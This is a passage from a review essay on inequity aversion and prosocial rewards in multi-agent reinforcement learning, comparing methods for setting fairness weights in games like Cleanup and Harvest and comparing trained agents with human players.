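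Agents with all three changes did better in all four versions. When rewards in Harvest were unequal, both types of agent now harvested, inequity-averse agents fired less, and the high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game. The gap between wide-beam and standard agents also closed. In Coins, the inequity-averse agents learned to take only their own coins, and did so faster than under the original formula.

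Demir and colleagues tested the three changes only together, but the set-ups narrow down what each contributed. Both agents in Coins can see the whole grid, so local reporting makes no difference there, and the gains must come from scaling and the new weights. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types of agent had similar ranges of smoothed reward, so scaling had little to correct. The gains there came from the weights, local reporting, or simply smaller penalties.

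### Is an agent's record a fair measure of its potential?

In the prison example, the range comes from the rules of the game. The learning agents have only their own reward histories, which record what an agent has achieved, and that may be much less than it could have achieved. Suppose an agent's neighbours have always kept it out of the orchard, so its smoothed reward has never risen above 2. If its smoothed reward is now 1, its scaled reward is 0.5. A neighbour that once reached 10 and now has 4 gets a scaled reward of 0.4, so it counts as the worse off of the two. The scaling can therefore hide long-term deprivation. It can also make an agent look worse off after a single lucky streak, because the streak raises the recorded maximum, which never falls, and so lowers all the agent's later scaled rewards.

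The ranges settled quickly in training, and in the versions with unequal rewards they reflected the difference in rewards. This is good evidence that the measure works when the designer has created the inequality and every agent gets a chance to eat. It doesn't cover the case where an agent's record is low because it was treated unfairly.

Scaling also ignores differences in how much agents earn per apple. An agent that earns 0.5 for an apple is treated as equal to one that earns 1.5, provided both are equally far up their own ranges. This makes sense if the penalty is meant to detect overeating, but less so if fairness is about what each agent ends up with. Demir and colleagues motivate their approach by comparing it to progressive taxation, in which people who earn more pay more. The weights follow that idea, but the scaling works against it by hiding how much more the high earners have.

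### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues do without reward reports altogether. People cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, but they can often guess by imagining themselves in the other's place, and these agents do something similar. During training, each agent $i$ receives the observations and actions of every other agent, but only its own rewards. It trains a network $f_i$ to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same network to the experience of another agent $j$:

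$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is what agent $j$ observed, $a_j$ is what it did and $o'_j$ is what it observed next. An agent that has learned that stepping onto an apple gives a reward of 1 will predict a reward of 1 when another agent steps onto one. This works because every observation is centred on the agent it belongs to and all agents earn the same reward for the same events.

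An agent that only cleans soon has no apple rewards in its recent experience, and its network could forget how to recognise them. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the network learns.

The agent adds up its estimates into a smoothed reward $e_{ij}$ for each neighbour, in the same way as the 2018 agents did with true rewards. An optional look-ahead adds what the neighbour can expect to earn next, according to agent $i$'s own critic $V_i$:

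$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\, V_i(o'_j)$$

The fraction puts the critic's value and the smoothed reward on the same scale. If an agent receives a constant reward at each step, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the critic's value about 100 times that reward. If $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, the smoothed reward is only 10 times the reward per step, so the formula multiplies the value by 0.1.

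The look-ahead is meant to stop a recent cleaner from looking worse off than it is. But the equation seems to apply the look-ahead to the agent's own position too. If so, it narrows the gap between an eater and a cleaner only when the critic assigns a higher value to the cleaner's position than to the eater's.

These assessments can enter learning through the reward or the policy update. In the reward, they replace the true smoothed rewards in the inequity penalties, and everything else works as in 2018. In the policy update, the agent's reward and critic stay unchanged. The agent calculates how much better or worse each neighbour's step went than its own critic predicted, and mixes these scores with its own advantage. If it strips a patch and its neighbours' prospects fall, their scores turn negative, and it becomes less likely to strip a patch again.

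The second method suits a benevolent preference, which adds the others' average result to the agent's own, but it works poorly for inequity aversion. With $\beta = 0.5$, an agent that is ahead of everyone moves half the weight in the update from its own score to its neighbours' scores. The agent incurs no penalty for being ahead, so it has no direct incentive to let the others catch up.

Rewards are less private under this scheme than they may seem. Mohamed and colleagues point out that companies that build self-driving cars have no reason to tell each other their cars' objectives. But these agents need a record of everything their neighbours observe and do, and a company might guard its cars' camera footage at least as closely as their objectives. The agents need these records only during training, after which each acts on its own observations.

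### Eight fresh runs

Mohamed and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as Guo and colleagues did in their tests, and let agents see the whole map in the main experiments. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest mean return minus one standard deviation across three tuning runs, then trained eight new runs from scratch with those settings. This answers part of a reviewer's complaint about the 2018 paper, because the settings could not be chosen based on the final runs.

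The results for Cleanup with five agents follow, with 95% intervals for the collective return.

| Preference | Source of others' rewards | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 248 ± 198 | 37 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 ± 107 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates with look-ahead, in the reward | 1,353 ± 93 | 270 | 252 |
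| Inequity aversion | Estimates, in the policy update | 590 ± 188 | 102 | 40 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, in the policy update | 1,286 ± 141 | 214 | 83 |

(Nash welfare here adds 1 to each agent's return before taking the geometric mean and subtracts 1 afterwards, so it can stay above zero when one agent earns nothing.)

Benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples but shared them least equally. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and the look-ahead produced about 12% fewer apples, but each ate roughly a fifth of them. The two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, where an equal split would have been 40%. Their Nash welfare equalled their average return of 270, which happens only when all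 agents earn nearly the same.

In Harvest with seven agents, the preferences rank differently:

| Preference | Source of others' rewards | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 211 ± 2 | 30 | 28 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | −1,935 ± 4,576 | 0.2 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates with look-ahead, in the reward | 271 ± 66 | 15 | 0.3 |
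| Inequity aversion | Estimates, in the policy update | 212 ± 3 | 30 | 27 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 657 ± 86 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, in the policy update | 416 ± 86 | 36 | 8.5 |

Benevolent agents that estimated each other's rewards earned twice the return of selfish agents and ate their apples about four times later in the episode on average. When they could see the true rewards, their total return was higher, at 657, but one agent received about 560 of it. The estimates were probably least reliable in this game, because the network that predicted rewards used image features that the policy had learned for other purposes, and the 50-point fine dominated the network's training.

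Nash welfare is a poor sign of cooperation here, because the highest value, 42, came from a control group whose agents ignored one another and only had their own rewards rescaled.

### The 2018 agent re-tested

The agents with inequity aversion and true rewards are a re-test of Hughes and colleagues' method. These agents have smoothed rewards, which the baselines used by Wei and colleagues and by Kim and Sycara lacked, so the results of the re-test are harder to dismiss.

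In Cleanup, the method still works with the newer algorithm when there are three or five agents. Five inequity-averse agents earned nearly four times as much reward as five selfish ones, and three earned 820, compared with 373 for three selfish agents. But with seven agents the advantage disappeared (345 ± 296 for inequity-averse agents and 313 ± 193 for selfish ones).

The weights had to be small, because agents with a strong penalty on being ahead harvested no apples in any tuning run. This is consistent with the earlier calculation of the penalty for eating an apple. For groups of three and seven, tuning selected $\beta = 0.03$ for the penalty on being ahead and no penalty on being behind.

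Mohamed and colleagues suggest that using true rewards lowers returns because they exaggerate how far behind the cleaners are. The evidence is mixed. The estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99, so agents using them without the look-ahead were comparing almost the same numbers. With five agents, the look-ahead doubled the return, and without it the estimates did worse than true rewards. This suggests that the look-ahead helped and that hiding the rewards did not. With seven agents, though, estimates without the look-ahead yielded a return of 1,069, three times as much as true rewards, and the look-ahead added nothing.

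Such similar inputs should not produce a threefold difference. The agents with estimates had a $\beta$ of 0.1 instead of 0.03, so a more likely cause is that the weights were chosen on the basis of three tuning runs. Mohamed and colleagues say they have not tested their explanations. The obvious test would be to give agents both true rewards and the look-ahead, but the paper reports that combination only for agents with a limited view.

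In Harvest, the group's mean return was −1,935 with an interval of ± 4,576 over eight runs, which fits one run at about −15,500 and seven near zero. Only fines can push a group's return below zero, and at 51 points per hit, the agents in the one bad run must have hit each other about 300 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. In the other seven, the group earned next to nothing, while selfish agents collected 211. The usual failure was therefore that agents almost stopped harvesting, and the large negative mean comes from a single run rather than from constant fighting in all of them.

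This does not show that the 2018 agents would have failed in their own setting, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Hughes and colleagues | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Earlier actor-critic method | PPO |
| Agents in Harvest | 5 | 7 |
| View | 15 by 15 squares | Whole map |
| Smoothed rewards | Agents see them | Only the penalties use them |
| Weights | Best results at $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0.05$ | Tuned for each game and group size |
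| Inequity-averse agents in Harvest | As few as one in five | All |

The last difference may matter most. In 2018, one envious agent among four selfish ones was enough. When every agent is envious, each 50-point fine gives its target a motive to fine others, and the run with 300 hits is what one would expect if this escalated. Hiding the smoothed rewards from the agents may also matter, since it makes the penalties harder to predict.

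In Demir and colleagues' tuning runs on their symmetric Harvest, ten inequity-averse agents did better than selfish ones, although all ten were envious and did not observe the smoothed rewards. The beam in this version temporarily removes its target from the game but does not lower the target's score, so one hit cannot create a 50-point gap. The size of the fine may therefore be what makes a fully envious group unstable. An experiment that varied only the fine, or only the number of envious agents, could test this.

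The claim about Cleanup has better evidence than the claim about Harvest, as it also held with a different algorithm in groups of three and five agents. Envy can protect a commons, but this depends on how punishment works and probably on how many agents are envious.

### Unfairness that lasts longer than an episode

Smoothed rewards reset to zero at the start of each episode, so they cannot show that the same agent does the unpleasant job in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues studied this problem in Escape Room, a game with a lever and a door. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever. If at least three of the five agents pull it at the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Inequity-averse agents reached this total whether they used each other's true rewards or estimates of them, but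 the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode while the other two earned the reward.

The researchers then gave each agent a running average of what it and the others had earned in past episodes, and reduced the reward of an agent that had been ahead. Inequity-averse agents with estimates then shared the work. The worst-off agent's return rose from −1 to 1.3 per episode, but the total return fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents coordinated poorly. They had no signal for whose turn it was, and exactly three of the five pulled the lever at the first step only 18% of the time, about as often as if each had decided independently.

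### A limited view and different tastes

Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead had shared Cleanup's apples evenly, but they earned nothing when they could see only the 15 by 15 squares around them, the view that agents had in 2018. With a memory of earlier observations, their return recovered only to about 400.

The estimates did not cause the problem, since they remained as accurate as before. Agents using estimated rewards earned 111 without the look-ahead. Agents with true rewards earned 573 without it and nothing with it. A critic trained on one agent's small window apparently misjudges the value of another agent's window, so an agent averse to being ahead reacts to gaps that do not exist. This is a serious limitation, because drivers and robots that cannot see each other's rewards can seldom see the whole map either.

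Agents with benevolence in the policy update were affected much less. They produced about 1,280 apples, as many as with the full view, and 1,725 with memory. An error in a neighbour's score adds noise to this update but does not create a penalty that could discourage eating.

Mohamed and colleagues also let two of the five agents in Cleanup earn 2 for an apple instead of 1, without retuning any settings. Agents then misestimated some of their neighbours' rewards, because each agent valued the others' apples at its own rate. The poorest agent still earned more with estimates than with true rewards, at 224 versus 117 under inequity aversion and 101 versus 1 under benevolence.

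The inequity-averse agents with estimates ate nearly equal numbers of apples, so the two with the stronger taste for apples earned about twice as much reward as the rest. This outcome is fair by Demir and colleagues' standard, and the agents reached it without a record of anyone's best and worst rewards. An agent that values every apple at its own rate is in effect comparing numbers of apples. This would not help when some agents can collect more apples than others.

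Agents given true rewards could tell that the two high earners were ahead, and an aversion to being ahead should have led those two to eat less or clean more. But the two ate about as many apples on average as the others. Because even agents with correct information did not act on it, the experiment cannot show whether agents do harm by judging others by their own tastes. Mohamed and colleagues suggest repeating it with true rewards and a strong penalty on being ahead, but in their tuning runs that penalty stopped agents from eating at all.

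## Where the preference weights come from

Hughes and colleagues chose their weights by trying a range of values and keeping those that worked best. Most later designers have done the same. Mohamed and colleagues searched separately for each group size and again for agents with a limited view. Their choice also depended on how they measured success. Picking settings by Nash welfare instead of collective return often gave a slightly lower return that varied much less between runs.

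Researchers can also search for the minimum concern for others that agents need. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) lowers the share of its own reward that each agent keeps until the group stops improving. In one game, the group's return was 295 when agents kept a third of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, with no further gain below that. In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner that collected no apples and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

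Other methods automate part of the choice. Kim and Sycara's gradient adjustment needs a weight chosen for each task only while an agent's own return and the group's return do not conflict. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language-model agent rewrites the programs that play the game and the process that produces them. The designer no longer sets a weight on fairness but still chooses the measure of group welfare to maximise.

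All these searches can produce useful agents, but they don't explain why an agent would have such a preference in the first place. The designer keeps the weight in place however much reward the agent loses because of it. If agents that collected more reward left more copies of themselves, an agent that left to clean the river should lose out to neighbours that stayed in the orchard and ate.

### Why free-riders should win

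Suppose a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A share $p$ always cooperates, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random. A cooperator earns $3p$ on average, and a defector earns $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$, so the cooperators die out.

Cooperators can survive if they meet one another often enough. Suppose each player meets its own type with probability $\sigma$ and a random partner otherwise. The average payoffs are then

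$$\text{cooperator: } 3\sigma + 3(1-\sigma)p \qquad \text{defector: } 1 + 3(1-\sigma)p$$

and cooperators earn more if $\sigma$ is above one third. Biologists and economists call this kind of pairing assortative matching.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proved a more general result, which *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarises. Their players put a weight of $1-k$ on their own payoff and $k$ on the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. Selection leads to a $k$ equal to the degree of assortment, so players become selfish under random matching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, such a player cooperates if $k$ is above one third, the same threshold as before. Selection here favours a form of morality rather than a dislike of unequal payoffs, so the theorem gives no particular support to the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

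Caring about others can increase an agent's own reward. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Stag Hunt, a lone prosocial agent gained by drawing its partner into the better equilibrium. Cleanup is harder because agents have a greed motive, meaning they can get more reward by defecting while others cooperate.

### Fast learning and slow evolution

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let selection set the weights. They used five-player Cleanup and Harvest with the same 50-point fine as in 2018. Each agent has a policy network, which chooses actions and learns quickly by reinforcement, and a reward network, which produces the intrinsic reward and changes only through evolution. The reward network is tiny:

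$$u_i = v_1 \max(w_1 \cdot f_i + b_1,\, 0) + v_2 \max(w_2 \cdot f_i + b_2,\, 0)$$

Here $f_i$ is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with agent $i$'s own number first. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ also have five numbers each. Evolution adjusts 14 numbers in all, including these ten.

This network could express a form of inequity aversion. If $w_1$ subtracted the agent's own number from the others' average, $w_2$ did the reverse, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ were both negative, the agent would lose reward for being behind or ahead of that average. The network is too small to compare the agent with each rival separately, so the result would be closer to Bolton and Ockenfels's model than to Fehr and Schmidt's.

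Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input. The backward-looking version uses each player's smoothed reward, which keeps 97.5% of its value at each step. At that rate, the multiplier on the guilt penalty would be 40, but neither paper confirms that the 2018 agents used the same rate. The forward-looking version uses each player's value estimate, which is its critic's prediction of future extrinsic reward.

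Training repeats these steps:

1. **Play.** The program draws groups of five from a population of 50 agents and runs 500 games in parallel.
2. **Learn.** Each policy learns from the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, while the reward network stays fixed.
3. **Score.** The program keeps a running average of extrinsic returns, in which each new episode counts for 0.1%. Intrinsic rewards do not count, so a reward network cannot score well just by paying out a lot.
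4. **Copy and mutate.** After a first period of 4 million steps, higher-scoring networks replace lower-scoring ones. Mutations shift the reward network's numbers by 0.1 up or down. Copied policies keep everything they have learned.

The researchers varied how they grouped agents and how they scored reward networks. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by counting the steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it used how far the agent's return fell below the group's average, which would also make an incompetent forager look cooperative.

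An individual reward network belonged to one agent and evolved according to that agent's return. All five players in an episode used a shared reward network, which evolved according to their collective return. In both cases, each policy evolved according to its own return. The table shows the results with backward-looking inputs.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
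| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As good as the 2018 agents | As good as the 2018 agents |

Individual networks under random matching mostly evolved to be selfish, as the theory predicts. Assortative matching without a reward network was not enough, probably because each policy still learned from its own apples. An agent grouped with cleaners can soon learn to leave the cleaning to them. With a reward network, the agent has a reason to keep cleaning, and the matching protects it from free-riders. But the program supplied the record of who had cooperated, and no agent could fake it. Wang and colleagues accept that such honest signals are not normally available.

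Forward-looking inputs did worse and made training less stable, even with a shared network. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the value estimates have to become accurate before the reward network can use them, whereas past rewards are reliable from the start.

### Why a shared reward network stops free-riding

Fehr and Schmidt's public-goods game shows how sharing works. Each of four players starts with 20 tokens, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Suppose a generous reward network makes its agent contribute all 20 tokens, and a selfish one makes its agent contribute none.

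If each player has its own network, a selfish network scores 12 tokens more than a generous one would in the same position, whatever the other three players do. Random matching gives both kinds the same co-players on average, so the selfish network leaves more copies.

If all four players share a reward network, there are no mixed groups. A group with the generous network earns 128 tokens in total and a group with the selfish network earns 80, so the generous network leaves more copies. A mutation towards selfishness changes all four players, so it removes the contributions that a lone selfish player would have benefited from. The reward networks are therefore completely assorted ($\sigma = 1$), even though the policies are grouped at random.

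The conflict remains among the policies, because one that cleans less than its partners earns more reward and leaves more copies. Cooperation apparently survives because learning is much faster than selection. A policy that cleans less keeps learning from the shared intrinsic reward, which pushes it back towards cleaning. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

Each policy's fitness is its own return, but the method selects intrinsic rewards by collective return. This selection depends on an assumption that Hughes and colleagues tried to avoid when they rejected a common reward as a baseline.

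Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread through the success of the groups that hold it even if it does not benefit each individual. The analogy is reasonable, but their model starts with groups whose members already share a norm. It shows that selection between such groups can produce cooperative preferences, but not how people came to share norms or whether human groups competed in this way.

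### Did inequity aversion evolve?

The shared networks probably do not measure the gap between an agent's own reward and the others' rewards. Wang and colleagues examined the best networks at the end of training and found that the weights in $w_1$ and $w_2$ were arbitrary but tended to be positive. Measuring a gap requires opposite signs for the agent's own reward and the others' rewards. With positive weights throughout, both parts of the network respond to something like the group's total recent reward, however it is divided.

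In Cleanup, either $v_1$ or $v_2$ ended up near zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. This is closer to the prosocial formula than to the Fehr–Schmidt one.

In Harvest, $v_1$ and $v_2$ were large and had opposite signs. A network with such weights can reward the group for eating up to a certain rate and penalise it above that rate. For example, $\max(E, 0) - 2\max(E - 10, 0)$ rises until the group's smoothed reward $E$ reaches 10 and then falls. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to prevent overeating. This fits this reading of the weights, but they do not trace the function the network learned.

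Rewards in Harvest were nevertheless very equal, so equal outcomes are not evidence that agents dislike inequality. The experiment also supports Hughes and colleagues' early-warning argument, but the warning does not have to be about fairness.

### Kinship and shared risk

The weight could also come from genetic similarity. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), each agent has a string of artificial genes. An agent's reward includes its partner's reward multiplied by $h$, the share of genes they have in common. If cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$, the agent benefits from cooperating when $hb > c$. This is Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology about when animals help their relatives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 3, so $h$ must again be more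 than a third.

In one experiment, 64 agents with different genes could recognise their opponents and learned to cooperate with those whose relatedness was above the threshold in Hamilton's rule. Without the genetic term in the reward, all of them defected. The agreement with Hamilton's rule is close to automatic, because the rule is the condition under which cooperation raises the modified reward. The genes did not evolve in these experiments, so the results do not show that the weight would survive selection.

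Shared risk can also preserve behaviour that seems to lower an individual's chance of success. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model copies of an agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only copies that choose the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that choose conduct do. Always choosing the task gives a copy the best chance of success in any one generation, but if every copy does this, they all die out the first time only conduct allows reproduction. The population grows fastest when 20% of copies choose conduct, although a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. The model shows that the best behaviour for one agent can wipe out a population of its copies, but it does not explain fairness, because the copies do not compare payoffs.

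### A guilt weight from a brain-imaging experiment

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, replace the search with a number calculated from human data. The data come from an experiment that Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. Participants in a brain scanner chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. On some trials they chose for themselves alone, on some they chose for themselves and a partner, and on others the partner appeared to choose for both. Each person's lottery outcome was drawn separately. Participants rated their happiness every few trials.

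Guilt here means the extra drop in a participant's happiness after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, not the partner, chose the lottery. Unlike aversion to being ahead, it depends on who made the choice, and a participant can feel it even after doing just as badly as the partner.

Mehta and Shah used data from 40 participants. They estimated how much each of nine kinds of outcome changed happiness, then subtracted the effect of a partner's bad outcome after the participant's choice from its effect after the partner's choice. The difference was 1.118. They used this number as the guilt weight $w$ in a similar game, where two agents take turns to choose for both over 20 rounds. An agent that chooses the lottery receives, apart from a scaling factor,

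$$r_{\text{own}} - w \max(m - r_{\text{partner}},\, 0)$$

where $m$ is the lottery's average payoff. The table compares the trained agents with people choosing for themselves and a partner.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People | 48% |

Agents trained with the calculated weight came closest to the human rate, but this is weak evidence for the method. Mehta and Shah trained the agents only once for each weight, so the small advantage over a weight of 1 could be chance. They also did not try higher weights, and searching for the weight that best matched the human rate might have worked at least as well.

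The weight is very uncertain. Its standard error is 7.39, which gives a 95% interval from about −13 to 16, and Mehta and Shah acknowledge that it does not differ significantly from zero ($p = 0.44$). They treat it as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

The units don't match either. The regression measures guilt in happiness points per bad outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the game multiplies the same number by a shortfall in payoff. The choice of happiness scale is arbitrary, yet if participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the weight would have been about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved almost selfishly.

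The link to the brain is weaker still, because Mehta and Shah used only the records of choices, outcomes and happiness ratings. Gädeke and colleagues found stronger activity in the left anterior insula, a region that earlier studies had linked to guilt, but their detailed analysis found only a weak response in a small cluster. They also compared each participant's brain activity with a known pattern for guilt, but the similarity did not predict how much guilt that person's happiness ratings showed (rank correlation of −0.06). These data therefore give no basis for reading an individual's reward weight from a scan.

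Gädeke and colleagues used a different statistical model and found a reliable guilt effect on happiness. However, people in the scanner chose the lottery about as often for themselves alone as for themselves and a partner, so guilt cannot explain why they chose the safe option so much more often than selfish agents did. A more likely explanation is caution about risk, which the agents lacked. The guilt term may therefore have reproduced the human rate without capturing its cause.

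The happiness ratings are also evidence against using inequity weights here. A model with separate terms for being ahead and being behind explained the ratings less well than one that accounted for who had made the choice.

### Fitting weights to what people choose

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it to estimate how much each agent in a Markov game cares about the others, on a scale from −1 (as keen to harm others as to help itself) to 1 (equal concern for itself and others). The method assumes that agents act almost optimally, know one another's rewards and treat everyone alike. A single number also can't accurately describe an inequity-averse agent, because such an agent wants others to earn more when it is ahead and less when it is behind.

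In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public-goods games. They grouped people whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which a person can switch between a cooperative and a defecting intention, each with its own reward function. About 21% of people switched often. Earlier studies had tended to label this group "confused" or "other".

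This is a problem for agents with one fixed reward function, but not necessarily for inequity aversion. In the four-player public-goods game, one defector was enough to stop a Fehr–Schmidt player from contributing, without any change in $\alpha$ or $\beta$. To show that the preference had changed, researchers would have to compare the switching model with a fixed-weight model that responds to what the others contribute.

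*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people's fairness preferences can change. In its experiment, 200 participants responded to ultimatum-game offers for themselves, then on behalf of a "Teacher", then for themselves again. After each decision for the Teacher, they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. One group's Teacher usually rejected only offers that gave the Teacher the smaller share, while the other group's Teacher also rejected offers that gave the Teacher the larger share.

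Participants with the second kind of Teacher later rejected more offers that favoured themselves. Their rejection rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70% of the money, and by 15 points more for offers of 90%. In the model that best described the learning stage, participants estimated the Teacher's envy and guilt weights and revised those estimates after each trial. People's weights therefore depend partly on those around them, and weights fitted to one group may not suit another. Such learning could also help a group develop the shared preference that Wang and colleagues' model assumes.

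### What each method can justify

How a designer should choose the weights depends on what the agents are for.

| Method | A useful agent | An explanation of human fairness | A faithful model of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes, for the game, group size and measure used | No, because the designer keeps the weights in place | No, unless the search aims to match human choices |
| Evolution | Yes, if selection rewards the group's success | Only if human preferences spread under similar conditions | No, because the scores use no human data |
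| Calibration | Not necessarily, because human weights may suit a game badly | No, because it takes the preference as given | Only if the weights predict new choices by the same person |

Calibration must meet the strictest standard, and matching one average is not enough. Blanco and colleagues measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each student and still predicted many individual choices wrongly in other games. A convincing calibration for Cleanup would estimate a person's weights in the game's units from some episodes, then predict when that person cleans in other episodes.

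## How the agents compare with people

Hughes and colleagues wanted to learn which individual tendencies lead human groups to cooperate, and to build agents with the same tendencies, in the hope that these agents would handle complicated group tasks as people do. Experiments with agents can only partly achieve the first aim, because it concerns people. If agents with simulated guilt clean a river, then guilt is enough to get a river cleaned, but people might clean it for some other reason.

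### Three games with buttons

The 2018 paper compares its agents with people most directly in its supplement, in an experiment modeled on the dictator game. Two agents are in separate rooms, one with a button, and the episode ends when the apples run out.

| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What it does | Which agents pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Left agent | Sends its uneaten apples to the right room | Those averse to being ahead |
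| Give | Twice as many on the left | Left agent | Adds apples on the right and leaves its own supply unchanged | Those averse to being ahead |
| Take | Twice as many on the left | Right agent | Removes the left agent's uneaten apples | Those averse to being behind |

Pressing the button never earns the presser an apple, and selfish agents did not press it in any of the three games. Only Take separates inequity aversion from altruism. An altruist would also press the button in Give, where it helps the neighbour at no cost, and a strong enough altruist would press it in Dictate. In Take, the button destroys food, so only an envious or spiteful agent would press it.

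Hughes and colleagues compare these results with human dictator games, in which most people give between 10% and 50% of the money. Like most people, the agents give something, whereas a selfish player would give nothing. But if the left room in Dictate holds 20 apples, an agent that presses the button after eating 18 gives away 10%, one that presses after eating 10 gives away half, and one that presses immediately gives away everything. All three count as pressing the button, although hardly any people give away everything.

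A match in direction is weak evidence because many preferences would produce it. A selfish player gives nothing, so any concern for the neighbour can only increase giving, and the designers had built such a concern into the reward. Matching the amounts people give would be harder, and the one-shot Fehr–Schmidt formula already fails to do so. The agents would have to reproduce the distribution of human gifts with weights that the researchers had fixed in advance.

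### People in Cleanup

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had people play Cleanup itself. They recruited 120 people through a university psychology department and formed 24 groups of five. Participants learned from tutorials how to move, eat, clean and fine, and how dirt in the river slows the growth of apples. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, and each apple was worth half a penny. Each fine took 4 points from the sender and 40 from the target.

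In seven of the episodes, players were identifiable. Each had their own colour, and a row of bars showed how much everyone had cleaned recently. In the other seven, players were anonymous, so the other four players looked alike to each player, who could see only their own bar. Half of the groups started with the anonymous episodes.

The researchers compared these groups with agents that care about their reputation for cleaning. Each agent adds this intrinsic reward to its apples:

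$$-\alpha \max(\bar c - c_i, 0) - \beta \max(c_i - \bar c, 0)$$

Here $c_i$ is a running count, fading by 3% per step, of the steps on which agent $i$ has cleaned, and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The formula has the same form as the Fehr–Schmidt utility, with work in place of income. On average $\alpha$ was about 2.7 and $\beta$ about 0.18, so the penalty for cleaning less than the average was 15 times the penalty for cleaning more by the same amount. McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition. To imitate anonymity, they gave the agents poorer information about how much the others had cleaned.

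| Average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Group's cleaning steps | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Every difference between conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The human episodes had twice as many steps and different growth rates, so only the relative changes are comparable. Being identifiable raised people's points by 25% and their cleaning by 18%, compared with 78% and 41% for the agents. The model therefore predicts the direction of both effects but overestimates their size, by a factor of about three for points.

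Even the direction was partly built in, because the agents' motive depends on the information that the researchers degraded. How groups organise the work is a better test of the model, because nobody designed that into the reward. McKee and colleagues report that the model predicted this correctly, with both people and agents taking turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories.

The evidence that people took turns is weaker than this suggests. The score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate in strict order. Five equally active players going in random order would score about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored much higher than that, but the people scored 0.62, barely above it. Their rise from 0.58 could simply mean that they shared the trips more equally. Groups with higher scores earned more, but sharing the trips more equally could explain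 this too.

### Did anonymity destroy cooperation?

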